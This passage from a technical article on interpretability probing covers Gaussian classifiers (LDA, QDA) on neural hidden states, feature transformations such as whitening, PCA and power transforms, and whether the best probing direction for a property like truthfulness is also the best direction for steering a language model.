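| 4 | 2.3% | 1.7% | 0.6 points |

The covariances are the same in every row. Once the means are far apart, few points are left for QDA to rescue.

The loss in fit, as opposed to accuracy, has an exact formula. Dine and Furon (2026), in *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy Based Unlearning*, calculate how much further a Gaussian with the shared covariance is from the true class distribution than one with the class's own covariance, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $\Sigma$ is the average of the class covariances, weighted by class frequency, the result simplifies to

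$$C = \frac12\Big(\log|\Sigma| - \sum_c \pi_c \log|\Sigma_c|\Big).$$

The true classes need not be Gaussian. In the example, $C = \tfrac12(\log 5 - \tfrac12\log 9) \approx 0.26$ in every row of the table, although the accuracy loss ranges from 0.6 to 24.2 points.

$C$ gives only a weak bound on accuracy. If the classes are Gaussian, Pinsker's inequality, which limits how different two distributions can be given their divergence, implies that LDA's error rate exceeds the lowest achievable one by at most $\sqrt{2C}$. In the example this is 71 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 5 points would require $C \le 0.00125$, meaning almost identical covariances.

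QDA also has to estimate its additional parameters. With two classes, a second covariance matrix adds $d(d+1)/2$ numbers. In large samples, each estimated number costs about $1/(2n)$ in fit on new data, where $n$ is the total number of examples. Separate covariances therefore start to fit new data better at roughly

$$n > \frac{d(d+1)}{4C}.$$

If the covariances differ only along one direction, as in the example, this takes about 2,500 examples in 50 dimensions and about 16 million in 4,096. If they differ in many directions, $C$ is larger and fewer examples are enough. The calculation is about fitting the whole cloud, so it is only a rough guide to classification.

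Reducing the number of dimensions first makes separate covariances easier to estimate. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, Ndiour and colleagues found that 29 principal components captured 99.5% of the variance in a layer with 512 features. Each class covariance then has 435 distinct entries instead of 131,328. However, principal components are chosen for their variance, so this step can discard a low-variance direction that separates the classes.

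Another way to save parameters is to give each class its own variances but ignore correlations, as in naive Bayes. Dine and Furon tried this while adjusting an image classifier to behave as if it had never been trained on photographs of aeroplanes. They calculated the adjustment from Gaussian models of the classes and compared the result with a classifier retrained without those photographs. In this case, ignoring correlations did more harm than ignoring differences in covariance between classes. The divergence from the retrained classifier on test images was 0.099 with separate diagonal covariances, compared with 0.062 with a full shared covariance.

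Classifiers that assume a shared covariance have also done well in direct comparisons. In the DenseNet layer that Ahuja and colleagues tested, using a shared covariance was slightly more accurate than using separate ones, and Zhu and Khalili's linear probe for harmful prompts had a higher AUROC than their quadratic probes.

To find out whether a linear probe is missing something, a researcher can apply LEACE and then fit a low-rank quadratic probe to the edited hidden states. If that probe does clearly better than chance on new data and a refitted linear probe does not, the classes differ in more than their means. If the quadratic probe also fails, there may have been too few examples to fit it, or the classes may differ in a way that covariances don't capture.

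## Can transforming the features make the assumptions hold?

When hidden states do not fit a Gaussian probe's assumptions, a researcher can transform them before fitting the probe. Whitening and other affine maps change only the coordinate system. Keeping only a few principal components discards the other dimensions. Square roots, logarithms and learned nonlinear maps change the shape of each class's distribution. More drastically, the researcher can train the network differently so that its features fit the assumptions from the start.

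An invertible transformation $z = f(h)$ can't add information about the label. Around any given point, it stretches or squeezes the space by some factor. The densities of both classes change by that same factor, which cancels in the log-odds:

$$\log\frac{p(z \mid 1)}{p(z \mid 0)} = \log\frac{p(h \mid 1)}{p(h \mid 0)}.$$

The lowest achievable error rate therefore stays the same. The transformation can help only by giving the best boundary a form the probe can represent, or by making that boundary easier to estimate.

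### Whitening

Whitening is an affine map that gives the data the same variance in every direction. Younes's spherized data are whitened using the within-class covariance. Whitening can't make either assumption hold if it fails for the original data, because an invertible affine map doesn't change whether each class is Gaussian or whether the classes have equal covariances.

It also leaves the predictions of plain LDA unchanged, as shown earlier for affine maps in general. The same is true of QDA, because the map changes neither the Mahalanobis distances nor the ratio of the determinants:

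$$(h-\mu_c)^\top A^\top (A\Sigma_cA^\top)^{-1} A(h-\mu_c) = (h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1}(h-\mu_c),$$

$$\log\frac{|A\Sigma_1A^\top|}{|A\Sigma_0A^\top|} = \log\frac{|A|^2\,|\Sigma_1|}{|A|^2\,|\Sigma_0|} = \log\frac{|\Sigma_1|}{|\Sigma_0|}.$$

QDA's log-odds otherwise depend only on the class frequencies, so every input keeps its score.

Whitening does change a difference-of-means probe, because the probe ignores covariance. After the features are whitened with the within-class covariance, the probe ranks inputs exactly as LDA does. In the earlier example with two correlated coordinates, whitening would raise its AUROC from 0.92 to 0.99.

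The effect can be just as large on real features. Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, looked for defects in photographs of objects such as pills and screws. They took features from EfficientNet-B4, a network trained on ImageNet, and scored each image by the distance from its features to the mean of flawless examples. At the best layer, ordinary distance gave an AUROC of 82.9%. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation raised this to 85.1%. Mahalanobis distance, which is ordinary distance after whitening, raised it to 96.7%, so most of the gain came from accounting for correlations between features.

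Shrunken probes change too. If one applies the map $A$, adds $\lambda I$ to the new covariance and translates the resulting weights back to the original coordinates, the result is

$$w = \big(\Sigma + \lambda (A^\top A)^{-1}\big)^{-1}\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the class means. The choice of coordinates thus determines what the probe shrinks towards. If $A$ divides each coordinate by its within-class standard deviation, the probe moves towards naive Bayes with shared variances instead of the difference of means. If $A = \Sigma^{-1/2}$, the formula gives $w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta/(1+\lambda)$, so shrinkage no longer affects the direction at all. A researcher who whitens with a poorly estimated covariance and then shrinks has undone the protection that shrinkage was meant to provide.

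### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the axes along which the data vary most. Keeping only the first few of these axes makes class covariances easier to estimate. Ahuja and colleagues kept enough components to retain 99.5% of the variance, which removed up to 90% of the dimensions in some layers.

The risk is losing a low-variance direction that separates the classes. Suppose that one coordinate has a variance of 1,000 and is unrelated to the label. A second coordinate has a variance of 1 within each of two equally common classes, and its class means are 4 apart. The gap between the means adds 4 to its overall variance, for a total of 5. That is just under 0.5% of the total variance, so a rule that keeps 99.5% would discard the second coordinate and lower the AUROC from 0.998 to 0.5.

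Rippel and colleagues found a milder version of this in practice. Their AUROC fell from 96.7% to 93.4% when they dropped the components that accounted for the last 1% of the variance, and to 87.1% when they dropped the last 5%. When they kept only the components for the last 1%, they still reached 96.1%. Defects showed up mainly in combinations of features that hardly vary among flawless objects.

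Their components came from flawless images only. A probing study usually computes them from both classes together, so a wide gap between the class means adds variance in that direction, and the gap is less likely to be lost. A narrow gap in a direction with little spread can still be lost.

The low-variance components are also the hardest to model. Rippel and colleagues used the Gaussian model to set a threshold that should have rejected 0.3% of flawless images. On a smaller EfficientNet, it rejected 13.5% with all components, 5.8% without the low-variance ones and 18.9% with only those. Dropping the low-variance components with PCA brought the false-alarm rate closer to the Gaussian prediction, but it also discarded information needed for detection. For a probe, choosing the number of components by cross-validated performance on the labels is safer than keeping a fixed share of the variance.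 Alternatively, shrinkage reduces the weight of low-variance directions without removing them.

### Powers and logarithms

Activations that can't be negative often have a long right tail, which a square root or logarithm shortens. Both functions belong to Tukey's ladder of powers, the family $h^\lambda$ with $\log h$ taking the place of $\lambda = 0$. The Box–Cox version is $(h^\lambda - 1)/\lambda$. For any fixed nonzero $\lambda$, it differs from $h^\lambda$ only by a shift and a rescaling, so plain LDA and QDA give the same predictions with either.

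Suppose a unit takes the values 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 in class 0 and 36, 49, 64, 81 and 100 in class 1. Both classes are skewed to the right, and their variances are 74.8 and 514.8. Their means are 11 and 66, so LDA puts its threshold at 38.5 and misclassifies the 36. Taking square roots turns the values into 1 to 5 and 6 to 10. Both classes are then symmetric with a variance of 2, and a threshold of 5.5 separates them perfectly. The square root equalises the variances here because the spread grows with the mean.

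The square root preserves the order of the values, so it can't change the AUROC of a probe that uses this unit alone. It can change the AUROC of a probe that uses several units, because the boundary is now curved in the original space.

Tukey's powers and Box–Cox do not work for negative values, which the hidden states of language models contain. The Yeo–Johnson transformation handles both signs:

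$$\psi_\lambda(h) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{(1+h)^\lambda - 1}{\lambda} & \text{if } h \ge 0,\\[2ex] -\dfrac{(1-h)^{2-\lambda} - 1}{2-\lambda} & \text{if } h < 0, \end{cases}$$

with logarithms where a denominator would be zero. Setting $\lambda = 1$ leaves the data as they are. Software usually picks the $\lambda$ that makes a coordinate look most normal over the whole dataset. LDA needs normality within each class, though, and two well-separated normal classes have two peaks when pooled. It would be better to fit $\lambda$ with a separate mean for each class.

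In *Power Transform Revisited*, Xu and Cormode (2025) applied Yeo–Johnson to every feature of three standard tabular datasets. LDA's AUROC was consistently but only modestly higher than with raw or standardised features. They also found that fitting $\lambda$ can fail badly on tightly clustered values. For the four numbers 10, 10, 10 and 9.9, the best Box–Cox power is about 358, and the transformed values are too large for double-precision arithmetic. To avoid this, they compute the fit in logarithms and limit the size of the output. A representation with thousands of coordinates could easily have a few that are nearly constant and cause the same problem.

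Transforming each coordinate separately also can't fix the joint shape of a class. Suppose $h_1$ is normal and $h_2$ equals $h_1$ or $-h_1$ with equal probability. Each coordinate is then normal, but the points lie on two crossing lines.

### What square roots achieved on frozen image features

Square roots became popular in research on learning new image classes from little data. Yang, Liu and Xu (*Free Lunch for Few-shot Learning*, 2021) trained a network on 64 classes and then gave it five new classes with one or five labelled images each. The features of the old classes looked close to Gaussian, but those of the new classes were more skewed. They took square roots of the new classes' features and estimated a Gaussian for each new class, borrowing means and covariances from the two most similar old classes. They then trained a logistic regression on samples from these Gaussians and the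 real images.

In *FeCAM*, Goswami, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied continual learning, where classes arrive in stages and the network can't revisit old images. They trained a network on the first 50 of 100 classes, froze it, and added ten classes at each of five further stages. Their method takes square roots of the features, fits a mean and a shrunken covariance to each class, and rescales each covariance matrix so that every diagonal entry is 1. It then picks the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance. The rescaling discards differences in variance between classes, so FeCAM is related to QDA but is not the Bayes rule for the fitted Gaussians.

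The table shows accuracy with and without the square root. For continual learning, it gives accuracy after the last stage.

| Task | Classifier | Raw features | Square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image per class | Logistic regression | 56.4% | 64.3% |
| One image per class | Logistic regression with Gaussian samples | 63.7% | 68.6% |
| Five images per class | Logistic regression | 79.0% | 81.3% |
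| Five images per class | Logistic regression with Gaussian samples | 82.3% | 82.9% |
| Continual learning, CIFAR-100 | Nearest class mean | 51.6% | 54.4% |
| Continual learning, CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis distance (FeCAM) | 55.4% | 62.1% |
| Continual learning, ImageNet subset | Nearest class mean | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Continual learning, ImageNet subset | Mahalanobis distance (FeCAM) | 58.1% | 70.9% |

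Accuracy rose in every row, but a better Gaussian fit may not be the reason. In continual learning, the classifier that uses covariances gained about twice as much as the one that doesn't, which is consistent with that explanation. But in the few-shot experiments, logistic regression gained more without the Gaussian samples than with them. A square root also stops a few large activations from dominating the comparison between images. Before the square root, the step from 81 to 100 is more than six times the step from 1 to 4, and afterwards the two are equal. Reducing the influence of large activations would help any classifier based on distances or weighted sums, whether or not it assumes Gaussian classes.

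More recent results suggest that the frozen features are often the bigger limitation, because a transformation can't recover distinctions that the network never learned to make. Xu and Krawczyk compared methods on CIFAR-100 when the network starts from scratch and the classes arrive in ten stages. FeCAM ended at 32.4% accuracy, compared with 46.5% for ADC, which keeps training the network and updates the stored class means as the features change.

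### Invertible networks

A normalising flow is a neural network that one can run backwards. Training adjusts it so that its outputs follow a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) describes adding a flow to a frozen autoencoder, a network that compresses a sentence into a vector and reconstructs the sentence from it. The flow maps the sentence vectors to a roughly Gaussian space, where researchers can edit them before mapping them back. It learns by maximising the likelihood

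$$\log p(h) = \log p_Z\big(f(h)\big) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right|,$$

where $p_Z$ is the Gaussian density. The last term accounts for how much the flow stretches the space. Without it, the flow could raise the likelihood simply by squeezing all the points towards the peak of the Gaussian.

A flow with a single Gaussian target makes the data as a whole Gaussian, which LDA does not require. To meet LDA's assumptions, the flow would need a separate Gaussian target for each class, all with the same covariance. Training it would then require the labels, and much of the classification could happen in the flow rather than in LDA.

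### Training the network to fit the model

One can also build LDA into the network. In *Simplex Deep Linear Discriminant Analysis*, Bolatov, Tezekbayev and Assylbekov (2026) replaced a classifier's usual softmax final layer with an LDA model and trained the whole network by maximum likelihood. When the means and covariance were free to change, training failed. On artificial data with three classes, two classes merged and test accuracy was only 66.6%.

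This objective is a poor guide to classification because the network can keep increasing the likelihood by shrinking its features, without separating the classes. If it multiplies all its features by a number $a$ between 0 and 1, and the means and covariance adjust to match, the Mahalanobis distances and predictions stay the same. But the Gaussian density rises by a factor of $a^{-d}$ in $d$ dimensions, so the log-likelihood grows by $d\log(1/a)$. In a flow, the stretching term cancels this gain exactly, but an ordinary network isn't invertible and has no such term.

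Bolatov and colleagues solved the problem by fixing the class means in advance. They placed the means at the corners of a regular simplex, the equally spaced arrangement that neural collapse produces. They used a spherical covariance, with a single variance to learn. Shrinking all the features would now move them away from their means. Each cluster can still tighten, but only around its own mean. Test accuracy on the artificial data rose to 99.4%.

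On real data, the method was about as accurate as a standard softmax layer on the same network:

| Network | Data | Softmax | Simplex LDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Fashion-MNIST (10 kinds of clothing) | 93.99% | 94.22% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 96.30% | 96.35% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 80.85% | 80.45% |
| BERT | AG News (4 news topics) | 94.40% | 94.37% |
| BERT | CLINC150 (151 kinds of request) | 87.11% | 88.12% |

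More flexible covariances did not help. With a smaller network on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 65.2% with a spherical covariance, 65.0% with a diagonal one and 59.6% with a full one. A spherical covariance can be a serious mistake for a probe on frozen features, as Rippel and colleagues' defect detector shows, but here the network can learn features that fit it.

Venkataramanan, Benbihi and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Latent Representations for Uncertainty Estimation using Mahalanobis Distance in Deep Classifiers*, redefine the classes instead. During training, their method, MAPLE, periodically identifies the classes the network often misclassifies, splits their features into roughly spherical clusters, and treats each cluster as a separate class. An additional loss pulls members of a cluster together and pushes different clusters apart. The splitting addresses classes whose features form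 several clusters, such as photographs of the same kind of object from different angles.

MAPLE then converts each Mahalanobis distance into a number that Venkataramanan and colleagues call the probability that an image belongs to a class. The number is the probability that a random member of the class would lie at least as far from the class mean as the image does. If the Gaussian model is correct, half of the class's members score below 0.5, even when no other class is nearby. The number can help flag unusual images, but it isn't the class probability that LDA computes with Bayes' rule.

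Eftekhari and Papyan (2025), in *On the Importance of Gaussianizing Representations*, built a Yeo–Johnson transformation into the layers of image networks and added random noise during training. A vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 71.5% to 75.3%. In the networks they examined, individual units stayed closer to a normal distribution than with standard layers. However, the vision transformer version fits the transformation within a single image, and the batch normalisation version fits it to images from all classes together, so neither ensures that each class is Gaussian.

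These networks are not evidence of how an ordinary network represents a property. In simplex LDA, the researchers chose the positions of the class means before training, so finding the classes there afterwards is expected. Similar accuracy doesn't imply similar features either. Müller and Hein's two vision transformers started from the same pretrained network but had very different class shapes. Finding out whether Llama encodes truth along a single direction therefore requires examining the unmodified model. Training for Gaussian features makes more sense when building a new classifier that is meant to be easier to inspect.

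### The cost to transparency

An affine map or a projection has little downside, because a researcher can rewrite the probe in terms of the original hidden state. If the probe has weights $w'$ after the map $h \mapsto Ah + b$, its weights on the original hidden state are $w = A^\top w'$. The same formula works for PCA, with the chosen components as the rows of $A$. The probe is still a single direction in the original space.

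After a coordinate-wise power transformation, the score is a sum of separate curves, $\sum_j w_j\,\psi(h_j)$. One can still plot each coordinate's contribution, but the probe no longer has a single direction. With square roots, a small increase in a coordinate has twice as much effect at 1 as at 4. The result also depends on the axes, because rotating the space before taking square roots is different from rotating it afterward.

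A learned nonlinear map can perform a computation that a researcher then attributes to the representation. In the earlier exclusive-or example, the class means coincide, so LDA can do no better than chance. If we replace $(h_1, h_2)$ with $(h_1, h_1h_2)$, which we can reverse wherever $h_1$ isn't zero, LDA is right about 96% of the time, as QDA was on the original coordinates. The information is the same, but the map has computed the exclusive-or, and a researcher who looked only at the flat boundary might conclude that the network had computed it.

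*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves a much more general result about a related method. Researchers sometimes test whether a network implements an algorithm by learning a map between the network's hidden states and the algorithm's variables, then checking whether changes to those variables have the predicted effects. If the map can be any nonlinear function, then under mild conditions any algorithm matches any network perfectly. In experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for networks with random weights.

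The learned maps also worked on held-out data, so testing on such data would not have exposed the problem. A more useful check is to fit the same kind of map and probe to an untrained copy of the network, or to random labels like those in Hewitt and Liang's control task. If the scores are still high, the map and probe can reach them without using anything the network has learned about the property.

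## What does a probe's direction reveal about the network?

Researchers use a probe's direction $w$ to detect a property by computing the score $w^\top h$, where $h$ is the hidden state. They also add a multiple of $w$ to $h$ to change the network's behaviour, which they call steering. The direction that best separates two classes is usually not the direction along which their means differ, so using one direction for both purposes is convenient but may not suit both.

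### Filters and patterns

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes between filters and patterns in the analysis of brain recordings. A filter is a set of weights that extracts a signal from noisy measurements. A pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. A surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs to know where the activity comes from, and a filter can be badly misleading about its source. Someone building a brain–computer interface for a paralysed patient mainly needs to extract the signal accurately, so a filter is the right tool.

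*Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a brain-imaging study, uses two measurements to illustrate the problem. The first equals $y$ minus some noise, and the second is that same noise. Adding them recovers $y$ perfectly, so the best filter gives both a weight of 1, although the second measurement is unrelated to $y$.

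To turn a filter into a pattern, one computes the covariance of each measurement with the filter's output. For a probe, this gives

$$a \propto \Sigma_h w,$$

where $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance of all the hidden states, regardless of class. In the two-measurement example, the output is $y$ and the second measurement is uncorrelated with it, so its entry in the pattern is zero. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies the same conversion to magnetic recordings of brain activity.

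For LDA, the conversion has a simple result. The overall covariance is the within-class covariance plus a term for the gap between the means. If $\pi$ is the share of examples in class 1 and $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$, then

$$\Sigma_h = \Sigma + \pi(1-\pi)\,\delta\delta^\top.$$

Multiplying by the LDA direction $w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$ gives

$$\Sigma_h w = \big(1 + \pi(1-\pi)\,\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta\big)\,\delta.$$

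The bracket is a scalar, so the LDA filter's pattern is proportional to the difference of means. This holds for classes of any shape, provided $\Sigma$ is the pooled within-class covariance and is invertible. In the earlier example with two correlated coordinates, LDA's weights are 5.6 and −4.4, while the pattern is proportional to $(1, 0)$.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a coordinate can differ between the classes and get no weight. If the covariance is the same as in that example but the class means differ by $(2, 1.6)$, the LDA weights are exactly $(2, 0)$. The second coordinate separates the classes fairly well by itself but adds nothing once the first is known. A researcher who looked for the property only where the weights are large would miss the second coordinate.

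Shrinkage makes this conversion inaccurate. With $\lambda = 1$ in the original example, the weights are about $(1.2, -0.5)$, and multiplying them by $\Sigma_h$ gives $(2.0, 0.5)$. The result makes the second coordinate appear to carry some of the property, although its class means are equal. For a two-class probe, it is therefore safer to compute the difference of means directly than to recover it from the weights.

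The difference of means is also ambiguous because it includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of examples. If the true statements in a dataset mention larger cities than the false ones, the difference of means includes city size. This difference describes how the network represents the data, but later layers may not use it.

### Mass-mean probes

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark used a similar argument against logistic regression as a way of finding a truth direction. Suppose that a network represents truth along a direction $\theta_t$ and some unrelated feature along $\theta_f$, and that the two directions are not perpendicular. The hidden state of a statement is then

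$$h = t\,\theta_t + f\,\theta_f,$$

where $t$ is $+1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones, and $f$ varies independently of truth.

Suppose the truth direction is $\theta_t = (1, 0)$, the direction of an unrelated feature is $\theta_f = (0.6, 0.8)$, and $f$ varies widely. Scoring statements along $\theta_t$ gives $t + 0.6f$, which mixes truth with the unrelated feature. The direction $(0.8, -0.6)$ is perpendicular to $\theta_f$, so scoring along it gives $0.8t$, which separates the classes perfectly. On separable data, logistic regression converges to the boundary with the widest margin, so here it converges to this direction, about 37 degrees from $\theta_t$. The difference of means is $2\theta_t$, because $f$ has the same average in both classes and cancels.

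Logistic regression finds the better filter for classification here, but it is a mistake to treat that filter as the network's representation of truth. The argument for the difference of means also depends on $f$ being independent of truth in the dataset, because if the two are correlated, the difference of means tilts towards $\theta_f$.

Marks and Tegmark called their alternative mass-mean probing. It has two versions:

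$$p(h) = \sigma(\delta^\top h), \qquad p_{\text{iid}}(h) = \sigma(\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}h).$$

They used the version with $\Sigma^{-1}$, which is LDA, on held-out statements from the dataset they had fitted it to. On other datasets, where the covariance could differ, they used the plain difference of means. Mass-mean probes carried over to other datasets about as well as logistic probes on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, but did worse on the 7-billion version.

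The probes differed more when Marks and Tegmark used them for steering. They gave the model two Spanish–English translations marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third for it to judge. They then shifted the hidden states at the end of the third statement by adding or subtracting the probe's direction. An effect of 0 means the shift changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model labeled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones, or the reverse.

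| Fitted to | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements | Logistic | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| City statements and negations | Logistic | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
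| | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The mass-mean direction had the larger effect in most comparisons, and by a wide margin on the smaller model. But the comparison was not quite fair, because the pushes differed in length. Marks and Tegmark scaled each push to move the probe's score from its value for the average false statement to its value for the average true one. For the mass-mean probe, that push is $\delta$ itself. For any other direction, it is the projection of $\delta$ onto that direction, which is shorter. If the cosine between a logistic direction and $\delta$ is 0.3, the logistic push is 30% as long as the mass-mean push. The logistic direction's smaller effect may therefore be partly due to its shorter push.

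The last two rows of the table also show why a direction shouldn't be called "truth" just because it changes true/false answers. The probes in those rows learned to tell likely from unlikely endings of text that states no facts, and they did worse than chance on some true/false datasets. Yet the mass-mean probe's direction had an effect of about 0.7 when used to make the model treat false statements as true. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because truth and likelihood are strongly correlated (0.95) in the translation statements.

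### A guarantee for the difference of means

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gave a theoretical reason for steering with the difference of means. Suppose a researcher has labels for truth, but the network uses a slightly different property, such as what people commonly believe. The network computes that property from its hidden state $h$ as a weighted sum, $\eta(h) = \beta^\top h + \alpha$. Adding $a\,u$ to the hidden state, where $u$ has length 1, changes $\eta$ by $a\,\beta^\top u$. The researcher has to find the safest choice of $u$ without knowing $\beta$.

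The argument assumes only one thing about $\eta$, that it predicts the researcher's labels better than any constant does. The loss must be convex, decreasing in the score of a class 1 example and increasing in the score of a class 0 example. Cross-entropy meets these conditions.

Therefore $\beta^\top\delta > 0$. If it were zero or negative, the average score in class 1 would be no higher than in class 0. As in the LEACE proof, replacing every score with its class average can't increase the loss. Replacing both class averages with the overall average then can't increase it either, because class 1's score can't fall and class 0's can't rise. The resulting constant predictor does at least as well as $\eta$, which contradicts the assumption.

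Pushing along $\delta$ therefore always moves the network's value in the intended direction. No other direction guarantees this, because if $u$ points even slightly away from $\delta$, some $\beta$ satisfies the assumption but gives $\beta^\top u < 0$.

The example with two correlated coordinates shows how this can happen. There $\delta = (2, 0)$, and the LDA direction scaled to length 1 is about $(0.78, -0.62)$. Suppose the network's weights are proportional to $\beta = (1, 2)$, which satisfies the assumption because $\beta^\top\delta = 2$ is positive. A push of length 1 along $\delta$ raises the network's value by 1. The same push along the LDA direction lowers it by 0.47, so steering with the better probe would have the opposite of the intended effect.

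EleutherAI calls the difference of means worst-case optimal in this sense. The guarantee covers only the sign of the change, which can be arbitrarily small, and it assumes that the network reads the property linearly at that layer. The difference of means also may not be the best direction for a particular network's $\beta$. If the researcher knew $\beta$, the most efficient push would be along $\beta$.

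EleutherAI derived a related result for LEACE when each example's label is known. When the two classes are equally common, the smallest edit that makes the class means equal moves every hidden state by half $\delta$ towards the other class.

### From the best probe to the best steering direction

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, a November 2026 study by Afshin Sadeghi and Daniel Becker, tests a range of directions between LDA and the difference of means. These are the shrunken LDA directions $w_\lambda$ from earlier, scaled to length 1, which approach the difference of means as $\lambda$ grows. Sadeghi and Becker tried 13 values of $\lambda$ from $0.001\tau$ to $1{,}000\tau$, where $\tau$ is the average within-class variance per coordinate, plus the difference of means itself.

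The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, reading and steering each model at a layer slightly before the middle. For truthfulness, the probe classified answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, as true or false. For sentiment, it classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The probing score was AUROC on held-out examples.

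They steered the model by replacing the hidden state $h$ with $h + a\lVert h\rVert w_\lambda$ from the last token of the prompt onward. For truthfulness, they measured how much this raised the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, they gave the model the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and measured the shift from negative to positive words.

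A stronger push usually has a larger effect, so a direction could look better simply because the researcher pushed harder. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared all directions at the same side effect on unrelated text,

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\,p_T(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $N$ is a set of 200 sentences from Wikipedia, and $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the model's predictions for the next token without and with the push. They steered at six strengths and interpolated to find each direction's effect at a fixed, small value of $K$.

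In the table, the best range contains every tested $\lambda$ whose result was within one standard error of the best. The last two columns show the effect of the best steering direction divided by the effect of the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker chose the best direction on one half of the held-out data and measured its effect on the other half.

| Property | Model | Best for probing | Best for steering | Best direction relative to $\delta$ | Same, with matched texts |
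|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | $\tau$–$3\tau$ | $316\tau$ | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| | Qwen | $\tau$ | $100\tau$–$316\tau$ | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| | Gemma | $0.3\tau$–$\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment | Llama | $3\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| | Qwen | $3\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| | Gemma | $\tau$ | $10\tau$–$32\tau$ | 1.27 | 0.99 |

In all six rows, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing was. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. For truthfulness, the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ was an excellent probe but had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means.

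Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the experiment at ten depths in each model, with six directions instead of fourteen. The separation appeared in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and property. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the difference of means did not steer the model at all. In four of the 59, the best ranges for probing and steering overlapped, but the steering range still extended further towards the difference of means. The 60 combinations are far from independent because they come from three models and two properties, but the consistency across depth makes it unlikely that the result depends on a lucky choice of layer.

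Most of the pattern follows from assuming that the model responds only to the part of the push that lies along $\delta$. The effect is then proportional to the strength of the push times the cosine between $w_\lambda$ and $\delta$. At the probe end of the range, this cosine was only 0.25 to 0.46, and with the side effect held fixed, the push could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as one along $\delta$. Across the 14 directions, the calculated effects correlated with the measured ones at 0.91 to 1.00.

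### How far to trust the intermediate directions

The calculation underestimates the effect of intermediate directions on sentiment, where the best of them beat the difference of means by 27% to 56%. It would be useful if a small covariance correction improved steering, but this result is much less stable than the separation.

In the sentiment experiment, the probe read the first 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only 24 words and the added phrase. Sadeghi and Becker therefore computed the difference of means on a different kind of text than they steered. When they used the steering prompts for both, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. The separation between probing and steering remained in all six cases.

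The matched texts had the opposite effect for truthfulness in Gemma, where an intermediate direction beat the difference of means by 87%. This was mostly because the difference of means became weaker, with its effect falling from 0.56 to 0.19 when the prompt no longer included an instruction to answer literally and only when certain.

The advantage also depends on the layer and the steering method. For truthfulness, intermediate directions clearly outperform the difference of means at only some layers. Sadeghi and Becker also tried rotating the hidden state towards each direction, which preserves its length. Intermediate directions then had 1.73 times the effect of the difference of means on truthfulness in Llama and 1.40 times in Qwen. However, their method rotates some hidden states more than others. With the intermediate directions, it rotated hidden states in the task more than those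 in the neutral sentences, so fixing the side effect did not ensure that the directions were applied with equal strength.

A third property shows that a good probe can sometimes steer well. Sadeghi and Becker asked the models obscure factual questions and steered them towards answering "I don't know". They looked at questions where a model's wrong answers varied from one attempt to the next. In Llama, steering along the difference of means turned 44% of these errors into abstentions, and steering along the probe direction turned 32%. The figures were 30% and 28% in Qwen, and both were 18% in Gemma.

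The study has other limits. For truthfulness and sentiment, it measures changes in likelihood, which may not change the model's answer. The side effect on Wikipedia sentences may not reflect the disruption to the task. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, the smallest values of $\lambda$ do not give true LDA directions.

Filters and patterns also transfer differently between models. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit linear maps between the hidden states of each pair of models. A difference of means is a displacement, so one can move it from model A to model B by applying the A-to-B map. A probe turns hidden states into scores, so to use A's probe on B, one has to map B's hidden states back to A and score them there, which is equivalent to multiplying the probe's weights by the transpose of the B-to-A map.

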